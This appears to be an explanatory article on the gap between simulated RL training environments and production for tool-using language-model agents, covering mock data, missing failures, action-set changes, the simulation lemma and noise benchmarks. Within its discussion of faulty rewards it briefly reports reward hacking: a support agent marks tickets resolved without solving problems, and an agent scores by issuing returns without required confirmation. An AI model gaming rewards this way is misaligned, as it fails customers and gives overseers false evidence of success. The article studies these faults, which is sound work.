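# Train–deployment mismatch in simulated reinforcement-learning environments: clean mock data, missing edge cases and different action sets

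## How agents are trained in simulated environments, and where these differ from production

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, calling a tool such as a database search or a payment function, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Many developers train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well. Much of this training takes place in simulated environments, resettable imitations of shops, airlines, help desks and office software. After release, the agent works in production, with live systems and data and real users. A train–deployment mismatch is any difference between the two settings that can change what the agent sees, what it can do or what effects its actions have. The resulting drop in performance is called the sim-to-real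 gap, a term from robotics.

Auriel W, in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, draws on work on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models and lists two relevant faults. Mock data, the invented records in a simulated application, are perfectly formatted, while production data have typos, missing fields and odd cases. The simulation also offers actions that do not exist in production, or hides ones that do. The list comes from years of reading agents' attempts by eye and gives no rates, so it shows that the faults occur but not how much harm they do. Both faults result from sensible engineering decisions, made because of how the training works.

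### The training loop

A customer-service agent that issues refunds might be trained in a mock shop, a small program with an invented database. In one task, a customer's kettle has arrived broken and she wants her money back. The harness, the software around the model, puts the customer's message, the shop's refund policy and a description of each tool into the model's prompt. The model answers with a tool call, such as a search for the customer's account. The harness runs the call against the mock database and returns the reply as text, and the model writes its next call. This repeats until the agent ends the conversation. One complete attempt is called a rollout. A scorer then checks the result and gives the rollout a number, and the harness restores the database to its starting point. After a batch of rollouts, the training software adjusts the model's weights. *The Training Grounds* (Lee,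 2026) summarizes such an environment as a dataset of tasks, a harness and a reward function.

In *τ-bench* (2024), Yao, Shinn and colleagues built a mock shop of this sort, with 500 invented users, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. A language model plays the customer, and Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025) found in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* that it sometimes drifts from its instructions. A rollout scores 1 if the final database matches the single outcome that the designers expected and the agent's messages contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. τ-bench is a test, but training environments have the same parts. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek defines every training task as a problem, an environment and a verification system.

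### The decision process and the group-relative advantage

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this set-up as a partially observable Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description. The *state* is everything that is true at a given moment, including each order, payment and account, and what the customer wants. The agent learns about the state only through *observations*, which here are the text of customer messages and tool replies. An *action* is a tool call or a message. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state after an action, the *observation function* gives the probability of each observation the agent then receives, and the *reward* is the score.

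A single reply rarely reveals the full state of the environment, so the agent acts on its whole history $h_t$ of earlier observations and actions. Its *policy* $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that it takes action $a_t$ after that history. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model with its current weights. In τ-bench, database transitions are deterministic because each tool is a Python function, so the same call on the same records always has the same effect. The only randomness in the environment comes from the simulated customer, whose replies are sampled from a language model.

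Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward in the training environment. Nothing in that objective refers to any other environment.

A common way to carry out the search is GRPO, group relative policy optimization. The agent attempts the same task $G$ times, and the scores are $r_1, \dots, r_G$. In the form that Li and colleagues give, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

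where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's scores, $\sigma$ their standard deviation and $\delta$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes every token of a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and a clipping rule limits how far one update can move the model. Some developers leave out the division: the Tongyi DeepResearch Team at Alibaba, in *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), use the score minus the group's mean.

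Under this formula, if all rollouts in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing, so the Tongyi team filter out problems that the starting model always or never solves. The formula also assigns a single advantage to the whole rollout, so a correct call in a failed rollout becomes less likely along with the call that caused the failure.

### Why builders keep the simulation clean

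Suppose eight rollouts attempt the kettle refund. Four follow the right procedure and score 1, and the other four score 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each good rollout has an advantage of about +1. If a random time-out changes one good rollout's score to 0, the mean falls to 0.375 and that rollout's advantage becomes about −0.77. The update then makes all of that rollout's actions less likely, even though the agent did everything right up to the time-out.

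Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same argument more generally in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*. If the same call in the same situation can return different replies, the same action can lead to different later rewards, and updates for it may even point in opposite directions. Their remedy is to keep a list of past calls and replies for each task. When the agent makes a call equivalent to an earlier one, the language model that simulates the tools returns the stored reply. The list averages only about 30 entries, and Lyu and colleagues report steadier training. However, because repeating a call never brings a better answer in this environment, the agent has no chance to learn when a retry is worthwhile.

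Another reason to train in simulated environments is that they can be reset. GRPO needs many attempts from an identical starting point, and a live shop cannot refund the same order sixteen times and undo the refund after each attempt. Li and colleagues also cite safety, privacy and the consequences of real mistakes. *GTM* (2025), which proposes a model that imitates tools, calls training with millions of real tool calls economically infeasible. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes training with up to 32,000 environments at once on roughly 400 machines, and DeepSeek's training needed millions of concurrent sandboxes, the isolated containers in which agents and their tools run. Few live interfaces would support that much traffic. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) points out that the easily accessible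 ones are often read-only, which makes them little use to an agent whose task is to change a record.

Automatic scoring also makes simulated tasks cleaner than real ones. Yao and colleagues designed the "simplest possible" database schemas and rules to keep the parts consistent with one another. They also rewrote each customer's instructions until only one final database could be correct, because the automatic comparison needs a single right answer. A request with two defensible outcomes, which a human clerk would take to a supervisor, does not fit this format and is left out of the task set regardless of how often such requests occur in real shops.

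The LongCat environments are built to have complete data. The pipeline first draws a chain of tools, then fills each tool's database with everything the tool depends on. It adds another tool only if the existing records already meet that tool's requirements. This is sensible because, as the team explain, a correct sequence of calls can fail in an inconsistent database, and the scorer then marks a right solution as wrong. But an order with a missing customer record, for example, is unlikely to arise in such an environment. The same report calls real environments "inherently imperfect" and describes its own training settings as idealised.

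*Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of environment: real services, language models that generate tool replies, and offline programs that act on real records or state files. Each differs from production in its own way. Model-generated replies are easy to scale but can contradict one another over a long session. *ParaAgent* (2026) combines approaches: fixed rules reject malformed calls, a language model fine-tuned on 241,949 real request–reply pairs answers the valid ones, and a cache stores the answers for reuse.

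Even real services can reach the agent in a cleaned-up form. The Tongyi team train partly against live web search, but they found the raw interfaces too volatile. When replies were slow, failed or inconsistent, the team could not tell a weak agent from a bad connection. They therefore added a layer that limits the rate of calls, stores results, retries after time-outs and switches to a backup source when a service goes down, which gives the agent a stable, deterministic interface. This causes no mismatch if the released agent uses the same services through the same layer.

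Clean simulation can still be useful for training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that, in one experiment, reinforcement learning on synthetic agent tasks alone substantially improved performance on three separate tool-use benchmarks. Developers can also make mocks more realistic. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the company's staff and outside partners used the model in their daily work and voluntarily returned data, which DeepSeek used to build mock tools that copy the input formats, output structures and behavioural limits of the real ones. The degree of mismatch can therefore vary, and developers can choose which parts of it to reduce.

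### The refund agent moves to a real shop

In the mock shop the agent has five tools: `find_customer`, `get_order`, `check_policy`, `refund_order` and `close_ticket`. (The agent can also message the customer in both shops, so the count leaves messages out.) Every customer has one complete record, and every valid call succeeds at once. Mock tools do return errors, but these result from the agent's own actions. For example, τ-bench refuses a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. In the real shop, problems also occur when the agent has made no mistake.

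| | Mock shop | Real shop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | One per person, all fields filled | Duplicates, empty postcodes, two date formats | Data noise |
| Order status | Always current | Sometimes a copy some minutes old | Data noise, in most cases |
| Valid tool calls | Always succeed | Some time out, a few of them after the money has gone | Missing failure |
| Requests | One order, one card, full refund | Also a partial refund on a merged account | Missing edge case |
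| Refund tool | `refund_order` | `refund_item`, which needs an amount | Action set |
| Permissions | No limit | Refunds above 100 dollars need approval | Action set |
| Further tools | None | `request_approval`, `transfer_to_human` | Action set |

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose sorting such discrepancies by where they occur in the decision process. They define the gap of a policy $\pi$ as $G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$, where $\psi_s$ and $\psi_r$ are the same performance measure in simulation and in reality, and trace it to observation, action, transition and reward. With some adjustment, their scheme precisely defines the differences in the table.

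*Data noise* is a difference in the observation function. The facts and the tool call are the same in both shops, but the agent in the real shop receives text with errors, gaps or formats that the mock shop never produces. For example, a customer's name may appear in two spellings, although she still bought only one kettle.

A *missing failure* is a difference in the transition function. In production, a call can have a result that has no probability, or almost none, for the same call in the same state in the simulation. *C-World* (2026), which builds environments for agents, places failures, time-outs and "state drift" in the same component. A *missing edge case* is a difference in the distribution of tasks and starting states. An edge case is a rare but legitimate situation that the usual procedure does not cover, and it is missing if no training task begins in it or leads to it. Describing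 missing edge cases therefore requires a starting distribution, which Li and colleagues' definition does not include. *C-World* and Lee both treat the distribution of tasks as a separate component. In both missing failures and missing edge cases, the agent needs a procedure that it never had occasion to practise, such as checking whether a refund went through before sending it again.

An *action-set difference* is a difference between training and production in the agent's action space, which is the list of tools with their parameters, permissions and effects. A tool may exist only in training, like `refund_order`, or only in production, like `transfer_to_human`. A tool may also have the same name in both but do different things.

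These categories can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the agent reads that an order is still in the warehouse when it has already left. If the reading tool fetched an old copy while the main database was correct, the fault lies in the observation function, and this is data noise. If the record was correct when the agent read it but the parcel left while the customer was typing, the change belongs to the simulator's transitions, and a mock shop in which nothing happens between the agent's calls can never produce it. If the main database itself is wrong and the refund tool acts on the wrong entry, the error is part of the shop's state. A builder can classify such cases by asking which part of the simulator would have to change to reproduce the event: the code that returns records, the code that updates the world, or the starting data.

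A tool with a wrong description is similarly ambiguous. Suppose the description of `refund_item` specifies an amount in dollars, but the tool takes cents. This is an observation error because the agent reads the description. But if the tool had the same description in training and did take dollars, only the effect of the call has changed, so the difference is in the action set. Liu and colleagues' classification shows the same ambiguity, since they list reworded tool descriptions under observation and extra tools with empty or incorrect parameter descriptions under action.

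Permission limits are classed under the action set rather than as failures because they are lasting and intended, although the agent sees a call that did not work in both cases. Retrying after a time-out is often sensible, but retrying a refund that exceeds the agent's authority is pointless or worse. The type of difference also affects the remedy. Domain randomization, which trains an agent across many random variants of a simulator, can expose it to misspelt names and slow replies, but it will not teach the agent to use `request_approval` unless some variant contains that tool.

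### Faults that resemble a mismatch

A *faulty reward* can make an agent do well in training and badly in production even when the two environments are identical. Auriel W describes a support agent that earns its reward whenever a ticket changes from open to resolved, so it learns to click "resolve" without solving the customer's problem. It would learn the same behaviour in an exact copy of the real shop. Developers can detect the fault in simulation by scoring the same rollouts against what the customer needed. Milder versions are common. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can score 1 in τ-bench even if it issued a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires. Liu and colleagues count reward as a fourth source of the sim-to-real gap, citing tools that cost money or take time in production but not in training. That is a real mismatch, but it concerns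 what counts as success, whereas noise, missing cases and action sets concern the shop itself.

A *broken environment* is harder to identify because its faults can look like realism. In another of Auriel W's examples, a mock sales database has a caching bug and, under load, returns data that are minutes old. The agent acts sensibly on what it reads, receives a penalty, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. A real sales database may also return old data, but scoring in the broken environment doesn't account for the fault and so penalizes the right response to it. Other faults, such as data left in the database by a previous rollout, have no counterpart in production. Auriel W's rule of thumb is that an environment that fails more than 5 percent of the time needs repair before anyone blames the model. Yet Lee reports that the developers of Step-DeepResearch, a research agent, made 5 to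 10 percent of tool calls fail on purpose during training. The failure rate alone therefore can't show whether an environment is broken. That depends on whether the builder knows about the failures and whether an agent that responds sensibly to them can still earn the full score.

The *numerical mismatch* between training and inference software is a separate problem with a similar name. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how it arises. One program generates the rollouts quickly and another computes the weight updates. Both load the same weights, but they differ in low-level code, in the order of additions and in numerical precision, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The rollouts therefore come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*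 (2025) uses the term "deployment gap" to mean that weights tuned under one program are not necessarily the best for the other. It proposes a different number format as a fix, and *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other fixes, including low-level code whose results do not depend on how many requests run together. All of these concern the arithmetic inside the model. The refund agent would have the numerical problem even if it trained in the real shop, and fixing it would not prepare the agent for a merged account.

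## What theory predicts when a policy leaves its simulator

The sim-to-real gap, $G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$, is a policy's simulated score minus its real one. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) specifies that both scores must use the same measure. If the mock shop's score comes from comparing final databases and the real shop's comes from averaging customer ratings, their difference is not a gap in this sense.

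A large $G$ means that the simulated score overstated the agent's real performance. $G$ does not measure how good the agent is, since an agent that fails every task in both shops has a gap of zero. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same name for a different quantity, the best real score any policy could reach minus this policy's real score. Suppose the refund agent scores 0.9 in the mock shop and 0.7 in the real one, where the best possible agent would score 0.95. Then $G$ is 0.2, while the agent's shortfall from the best possible is 0.25. When the tools change, one of these quantities can be large while the other is zero.

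### A bound from running both shops side by side

Suppose two copies of the agent work on the same task, one in each shop. The task lasts at most $H$ steps and ends with a reward between 0 and 1. Suppose also that, as long as the two runs have been identical, the distributions of the two shops' next responses are within total variation distance $\delta$, meaning that the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most $\delta$. The two responses can then be drawn jointly so that they agree with probability at least $1-\delta$, which is called a coupling.

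Both runs start from the same history. As long as the histories match, the policy gives every action the same probability in both shops, so the two copies can use the same random numbers and make the same call. The shops then respond identically with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the argument repeats. The runs therefore stay identical through all $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^H$. Identical runs earn identical rewards, and the rewards of runs that have parted differ by at most 1. So

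$$|G(\pi)| \le 1-(1-\delta)^H \le H\delta$$

The last step holds because the chance that at least one of $H$ things goes wrong cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances.

With $\delta = 0.02$ and $H = 30$, the runs stay identical with probability $0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$, so the agent can lose at most about 0.45. At the same $\delta$, it loses less than 0.1 on a five-step task but can lose up to 0.87 on a hundred-step task. The simpler bound $H\delta$ gives 0.6 for thirty steps and 2 for a hundred, and a bound of 2 is uninformative because the score cannot exceed 1.

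This is closely related to the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Their algorithm explores an unknown environment and builds a model of it, so they needed to know how accurate the model must be before a plan made in it can be trusted. If every transition probability and expected reward in the model is within a small enough tolerance of its true value, a policy's return over $T$ steps in the model is within $\varepsilon$ of its true return. The tolerance shrinks with the square of the number of steps and the square of the number of states. A shop's database has so many possible states that this version of the lemma gives no usable figure for it, whereas the coupling argument doesn't depend on the number of states.

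*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) connects the two. Later textbook versions of the lemma add a new error at each step, even after the runs have diverged, so over long tasks the total probability of divergence exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap after $t$ steps, which is at least $(1-\delta)^t$ in the notation above. The older bound is the linear approximation to theirs, just as $H\delta$ approximates $1-(1-\delta)^H$. They also consider rewards that arrive at every step. With the same $\delta$ and 30 steps worth up to one point each, the worst loss is about 7.3 points, or 24 percent, because the agent keeps what it earned before the runs diverged.

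They also show that if training finds the best policy for the simulator, that policy's real score falls short of the best achievable by at most twice the bound, because the simulated score may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the truly best one. In the 30-step example, this limit is 0.91, nearly the whole scale.

Applying this theory to a language-model agent requires deciding which responses count as different. Real customers do not have the names in the mock database, so comparing text literally would put $\delta$ close to 1 at the first step. Grouping responses that call for the same action gives a useful $\delta$, provided the agent treats all members of a group alike. If the agent handles "Katherine" well and "Kathrine" badly, the two belong in separate groups and $\delta$ rises.

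### Why recovery matters more than the number of differences

The bound assumes that the agent loses all later reward the first time the two environments diverge. Lobel and Parr show that no one can tighten their version without further assumptions, using an example with two states. One state gives one point of reward at every step, and the other gives none and has no exit. In one environment the agent stays in the rewarding state forever, while in the other it has a small probability at each step of moving to the state with no exit. Most mishaps in a shop are milder. For example, a duplicate customer record may require only one extra search.

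Jamieson, in lecture slides on statistical reinforcement learning at the University of Washington, gives an exact form of the lemma that takes this into account. Its finite-horizon counterpart is easy to derive. Let $V_r(x)$ be the score that the agent can expect if it continues in the real shop from situation $x$. Then

$$G(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_s\left[V_r(x_t^{s}) - V_r(x_t^{r})\right]$$

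where $x_t^{s}$ and $x_t^{r}$ are the situations that the simulated and the real response to the same call would produce at step $t$, and the expectation runs over simulated rollouts. Each difference counts only as much as it changes the agent's prospects. If a differing response lowers the expected score by at most $c$, the gap is at most $H\delta c$. With $c = 0.1$, the figures from the earlier example give 0.06 instead of 0.6, although the shops differ exactly as often.

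One can also sum along the real run and measure prospects in the simulator, as *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) does. In this form, a fault in a part of the shop that the agent never visits adds nothing to the gap, so two agents trained in the same mock shop can have very different gaps.

In imitation learning, where a policy copies an expert, recovery makes a similar difference. A policy that departs from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ in situations on the expert's path can incur an extra cost of up to $T^2\varepsilon$ over $T$ steps, because one mistake can lead to situations that the expert never demonstrated. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$ if a single mistake adds at most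 $u$ to the cost when the expert finishes the task from there. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ does not grow with the length of the task. This better bound holds only if the policy keeps its error rate at $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, including those its mistakes lead to. The refund agent can meet the corresponding condition only if it behaves sensibly after a time-out or a duplicate record, and it never practises handling these in a clean mock shop.

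### Situations that training never reaches

Suppose one real request in 10,000 involves a merged account and the mock shop has none. Under the bound, this difference in starting situations adds at most 0.0001 to the gap. But the agent may fail on almost every merged account, and sending money to the wrong person can do far more harm than a score between 0 and 1 reflects.

The training objective is an average over training tasks, so a situation with probability zero contributes nothing to it. Training can still change the agent's behaviour in that situation, because updates alter weights that the agent also uses in it, but the change isn't based on any reward received there.

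Including the edge case at its real frequency hardly helps. If a merged account appears once in 10,000 rollouts, a training run of 50,000 rollouts contains five on average. But GRPO runs a group of rollouts on each task. With groups of sixteen, 50,000 rollouts cover 3,125 tasks, and there is a 73 percent chance that none of them involves a merged account. If one does, and the agent succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts at such tasks, there is a 72 percent chance that all sixteen attempts fail, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. The chance that the run contains any informative group on merged accounts is therefore about 8 percent. A filter like the Tongyi team's could even remove the task before training begins.

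When a rare event happens in the middle of a rollout, such as a time-out after the money has been sent, its five occurrences probably fall in five separate groups. In each group, the update may penalize sensible steps, as it did with the timed-out kettle refund.

Builders can respond by making rare cases common. If 1 percent of tasks involve merged accounts, the same run includes about 31 groups of them, and eight or nine of those groups contain at least one success. But builders can do this only for cases they know about. Kearns and Singh's guarantee has the same limit. It applies only to "known" states, in which their algorithm has tried every action often enough to estimate its effects. The algorithm replaces all other states with a single state that gives no reward and cannot be left. The required number of tries is also large, and in their analysis, halving the tolerated error multiplies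 it by sixteen.

### Removed, added and altered actions

Let $A_s$ be the set of actions available in training and $A_r$ the set available in production. The simulation lemma compares environments with the same actions, so a change in the action set needs separate treatment.

An action is *altered* if it belongs to both sets but has different effects, as when `refund_item` switches from dollars to cents. The bound covers this case. If nothing else differs, the two runs stay identical until the agent first calls the tool, so the gap is at most the probability that it ever does. For a refund agent that probability is close to 1, so the bound does not rule out total failure. Such a failure is plausible because a customer owed 40 dollars would receive 40 cents.

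An action is *removed* if it is in $A_s$ but not in $A_r$, like `refund_order`. We can treat it as an altered action that now returns an error and changes nothing, so the same bound applies. The agent's actual loss depends on whether it finds a substitute. In practice, the list of tools in the prompt also changes, so the two runs differ from the start. The bound then holds only if the agent ignores changes in the list that do not concern the tool it is about to use. This is a strong assumption for a model that chooses tools by reading their descriptions.

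The bound misses most of the loss from an *added* action, one in $A_r$ but not in $A_s$. Suppose a customer has a complaint that only a manager can settle, and the real shop has the tool `transfer_to_human`. An agent that never calls it fails in both the mock shop and the real one, so $G$ is zero, although a transfer would have earned full marks. The loss appears only in the shortfall from the best possible policy. Lobel and Parr's factor of two cannot limit that shortfall, because the best real policy uses an action with no counterpart in the simulator. If the agent does call the new tool, the simulator has no response to compare with the result.

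Robotics research is of little help here. Da and colleagues attribute the action gap to simplified movements and to delays between command and motion. Both change what an action does rather than which actions are available.

### Training for a range of possible shops

So far the simulator has been a single environment that is wrong in some respects. A builder who does not know how production will differ can instead train for a set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible environments. A *robust decision process* optimizes for the worst of them:

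$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M \in \mathcal{U}}\ \psi_M(\pi)$$

where $\psi_M(\pi)$ is the policy's score in environment $M$. Liu and colleagues list a version of this method, distributionally robust learning, among the classical remedies for transition gaps that agent developers could adopt. It guarantees a minimum score in every environment in the set. The guarantee says nothing about environments outside it.

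Optimising for the worst case makes an agent cautious, which can lower its average success. Suppose some shops have current records and others have stale ones. An agent that refunds at once succeeds every time with current records and in 60 percent of cases with stale ones. An agent that first confirms every detail with the customer succeeds in 80 percent of cases in both kinds of shop, because some customers give up. The robust choice is to confirm everything, but if nine shops in ten have current records, refunding at once would succeed in 96 percent of cases on average. Enlarging the set of possible shops protects against more surprises but makes the agent more cautious. If the set includes a shop where no tool reply is reliable, the policy with the best worst case may be to do almost nothing. The usual way to make the computation manageable adds to the pessimism because it picks the worst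 case separately at every step, as if every call could fail in the same rollout.

The alternative is to maximize the average score over the set. In the example, this favours a third policy, which checks the date of the last database update, then refunds at once if the records are current and confirms the details if they are not. Its score is its 98 percent success rate minus a small penalty for checking the date.

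Chen and colleagues analyse this approach as an idealized form of domain randomization. At the start of each rollout, the simulator draws one of $M$ environments without revealing which, and training finds the policy with the best average performance. In the worst case, a policy's shortfall grows in proportion to $H$. With both randomization and memory of the rollout so far, it grows only with $\sqrt{H}$, apart from logarithmic factors, because the agent can infer which environment it is in and adapt. For linear control, *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) describes collections of systems that no single memoryless linear controller can stabilize, although a controller that uses past observations can.

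Two of Chen and colleagues' conditions are hard to meet in a shop. The real environment must be in the set, or close to environments that the simulator draws with positive probability. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other in a limited expected number of steps, $D$, which may be impossible after it sends a refund to a stranger. If either condition fails, the shortfall can again grow in proportion to $H$. The bound is more useful for identifying which conditions matter than for predicting how much an agent will lose, because it is very loose. It equals $D\sqrt{M^3 H\log(MH)}$ times an unstated constant. With ten environments, $D = 5$, $H = 30$ and a constant of 1, it is more than 2,000, although the largest possible loss is 30.

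Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the designer has randomized anything. After training on a limited number of environments, an agent cannot identify which environment it is in, because many are consistent with its training. The rules that apply are hidden from it even if it observes the full state, which Ghosh and colleagues call *implicit partial observability*. They prove that, if the true environment comes from the assumed prior, a policy's expected score at test time equals its score in a partially observable process that draws one of the remaining possible environments at the start of each episode.

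In one of their experiments, an agent had to name the item in a picture of clothing and lost a point for each wrong guess until it got the answer right. An agent trained with a standard algorithm learned to give one fixed answer per picture, so when its answer to a new picture was wrong, it repeated that answer indefinitely. A variant that tried labels in order of likelihood did much better on new pictures, but both had the same training performance, so comparing training scores would not have identified the better policy.

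Ghosh and colleagues also show that the best policy under this uncertainty may take actions that are suboptimal in every single environment. For example, an agent may need to check whether a shop's refund tool uses dollars or cents. If the unit were already known, checking would waste a call whichever unit it was, so the check helps only when the unit is uncertain. Training in a mock shop that always uses dollars removes the reason to check. Adding random behaviour doesn't generally solve this, because the right amount of experimentation depends on how uncertain the agent should be.

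One drawback of this approach is that finding the best policy exactly is infeasible in all but the simplest problems. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it by training four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalizing disagreement among them. On four video games with 200 training levels each, this ensemble beat a standard method on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, the standard method's score on new levels fell during training until it was lower than the untrained starting policy's, and the ensemble avoided this decline. Ghosh and colleagues call their approximation crude and doubt that it will scale easily.

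A policy can also gather information for later learning. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) proves that, in one class of environments, exploratory policies learned in simulation can make further training in the real environment efficient, even where a policy transferred directly would fail.

### What pretraining changes

None of these theorems has a term for pretraining. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on error messages, complaints about double charges, misspelt names and the documentation for many interfaces. A time-out that has probability zero in the mock shop may therefore still be familiar to the model from text.

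Pretraining can reduce several of the problems above. If the model already tends to check an order after a time-out, a differing response does less harm, so $c$ is smaller. If it succeeds with merged accounts half the time at the start of training, instead of 2 percent of the time, almost every group of sixteen contains both successes and failures, and GRPO can learn from them. The model may also use an added tool, since it can read the tool's description. In Ghosh and colleagues' terms, pretraining gives the agent a prior in which messy shops are possible.

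Reinforcement learning in a simulated shop where every valid call succeeds may weaken these habits. An agent that rereads the order after a refund earns the same reward as one that doesn't, so the reward does nothing to preserve the check. A step limit or a penalty for tool calls would discourage it. How much the habits weaken would have to be measured.

Pretraining also leaves gaps where the right action depends on a local convention, such as which language an interface requires. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which models understood a request in Chinese and chose the right tool, but filled in its parameters in Chinese when the interface required English. The error rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 5.5 percent with English requests to 46.5 percent with Chinese ones.

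## Tests that corrupt requests, data and tool replies

The simplest way to test how well a pretrained agent copes with faults that its training environment lacked is to add one kind of fault to a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that the agent can mostly solve. A researcher might misspell words in the request, or replace a tool's reply with an error message, while making sure that the task still has a solution. The drop in the agent's score measures the effect of that fault.

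This fall resembles the quantity $c$ in the theory above, the amount by which one differing response lowers the agent's expected score. It is not the sim-to-real gap, because both scores come from simulation. The gap also depends on $\delta$, which reflects how often responses differ. These tests don't measure $\delta$, because the researcher chooses how often faults occur.

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply the method to 199 single-turn tasks from five existing benchmarks. In each task, the agent reads a request and a short list of tools and has to produce the right call. Fixed rules compare the call with an answer key. The team use 22 types of perturbation to make 3,522 altered tasks. They test OpenAI's o4-mini and 20 models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The 21 models score between 52 and 78 percent on the unaltered tasks.

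Changes to the wording of requests and tool descriptions lowered every model's score by less than 5 points on average. Errors during tool calls lowered scores by about 30 points, and misleading tool metadata by about 40. A fourth group, duplicate and redundant tools, mostly lowered scores by 10 to 20 points and belongs with changes to the action set. Within each group, the effect differs greatly between types of fault, and some of those differences come from how the test assigns marks.

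### Typos, paraphrases and other languages

The wording group contains four kinds of change, all written by language models: typos in the request, and separate paraphrases of the request, the tool descriptions and the parameter descriptions. For the typos, the model is instructed to make two to four mistakes typical of fast typing and to leave numbers, dates and proper nouns unchanged.

Typos lower the accuracy of all 21 models, by 3 to 13 points, with a mean loss of nearly 8. The group average is under 5 points because paraphrased requests lower accuracy by only about 2 points and the two kinds of reworded description by less than 1 point each. With 199 tasks, the uncertainty on a single model's loss is about 9 points either way, so the evidence for a real effect is that every model lost accuracy.

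A likely reason for the difference is that an agent has to copy parts of the request into the parameters of a call. A paraphrase leaves names and numbers unchanged, but a typo can end up in the call. Zhou and colleagues list copied errors among the ways models fail here. The test may slightly exaggerate the effect of typos. When the team had another language model check 196 altered texts, it found none whose intent had shifted, but in one request the typos had changed a patient's name to "Jonh" and a doctor's to "Dr. Smmith", which the prompt was supposed to prevent. If the answer key still has the correct spelling, an agent that copies the name faithfully fails the task.

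Requests in another language have a similar effect. In the multilingual tests that Liu and colleagues cite, GPT-5 made errors on 13.5 percent of English requests and 28.5 percent of Chinese ones. A translation keeps the meaning of a request, as a paraphrase does, but it causes far more errors because the interface accepts only English values. The refund agent would face a similar problem if a customer wrote her city's name in Chinese characters and the shop's address search expected Latin letters.

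Real users are also vague, contradict themselves and change the subject. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests such behaviour in longer sessions. It uses tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and VitaBench, a set of interactive tasks modelled on consumer applications. A language model rewrites either what the simulated user writes (user noise) or what the tools return (tool noise). User noise covers ambiguous or inconsistent instructions, irrelevant detail, drifting topics and questions that test the limits of the agent's knowledge. Tool noise covers failed calls, incomplete replies, false information, misleading content and padding. Each result is an average over four attempts per task.

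| Success rate, percent | τ²-bench, clean | Tool noise | User noise | VitaBench, clean | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 81 | 61 | 72 | 53 | 45 | 45 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (thinking) | 73 | 57 | 65 | 51 | 41 | 41 |
| o3 | 70 | 57 | 68 | 50 | 46 | 44 |
| Qwen3-Max (thinking) | 87 | 56 | 78 | 47 | 34 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56 | 30 | 50 | 41 | 31 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 47 | 31 | 37 | 25 | 17 | 20 |
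| Mean of all 25 configurations | 64 | 42 | 56 | 41 | 32 | 33 |

The 25 configurations include several models both with and without an extended reasoning mode. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are much more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. They argue that a model can repair a garbled instruction from its knowledge of language, whereas a missing or false tool reply removes its only evidence about the state of the system. The τ²-bench results fit this well, with a mean loss of 22 points from tool noise and 7 from user noise. On VitaBench the two kinds of noise do nearly equal damage, so the ranking depends on the tasks. Among the kinds of user noise, contradictory instructions do the most harm and ambiguous ones comparatively little.

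Wang and colleagues take their noise categories from logs of real interactions, but they don't base the strength of the noise on production measurements. They tune the noise generator's prompt to do as much harm as possible to a strong reference agent (they give o3 as an example) while keeping the task solvable. Oddly, o3 loses only 13 points to tool noise on τ²-bench, the smallest loss of any configuration.

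### Errors in place of a tool's reply

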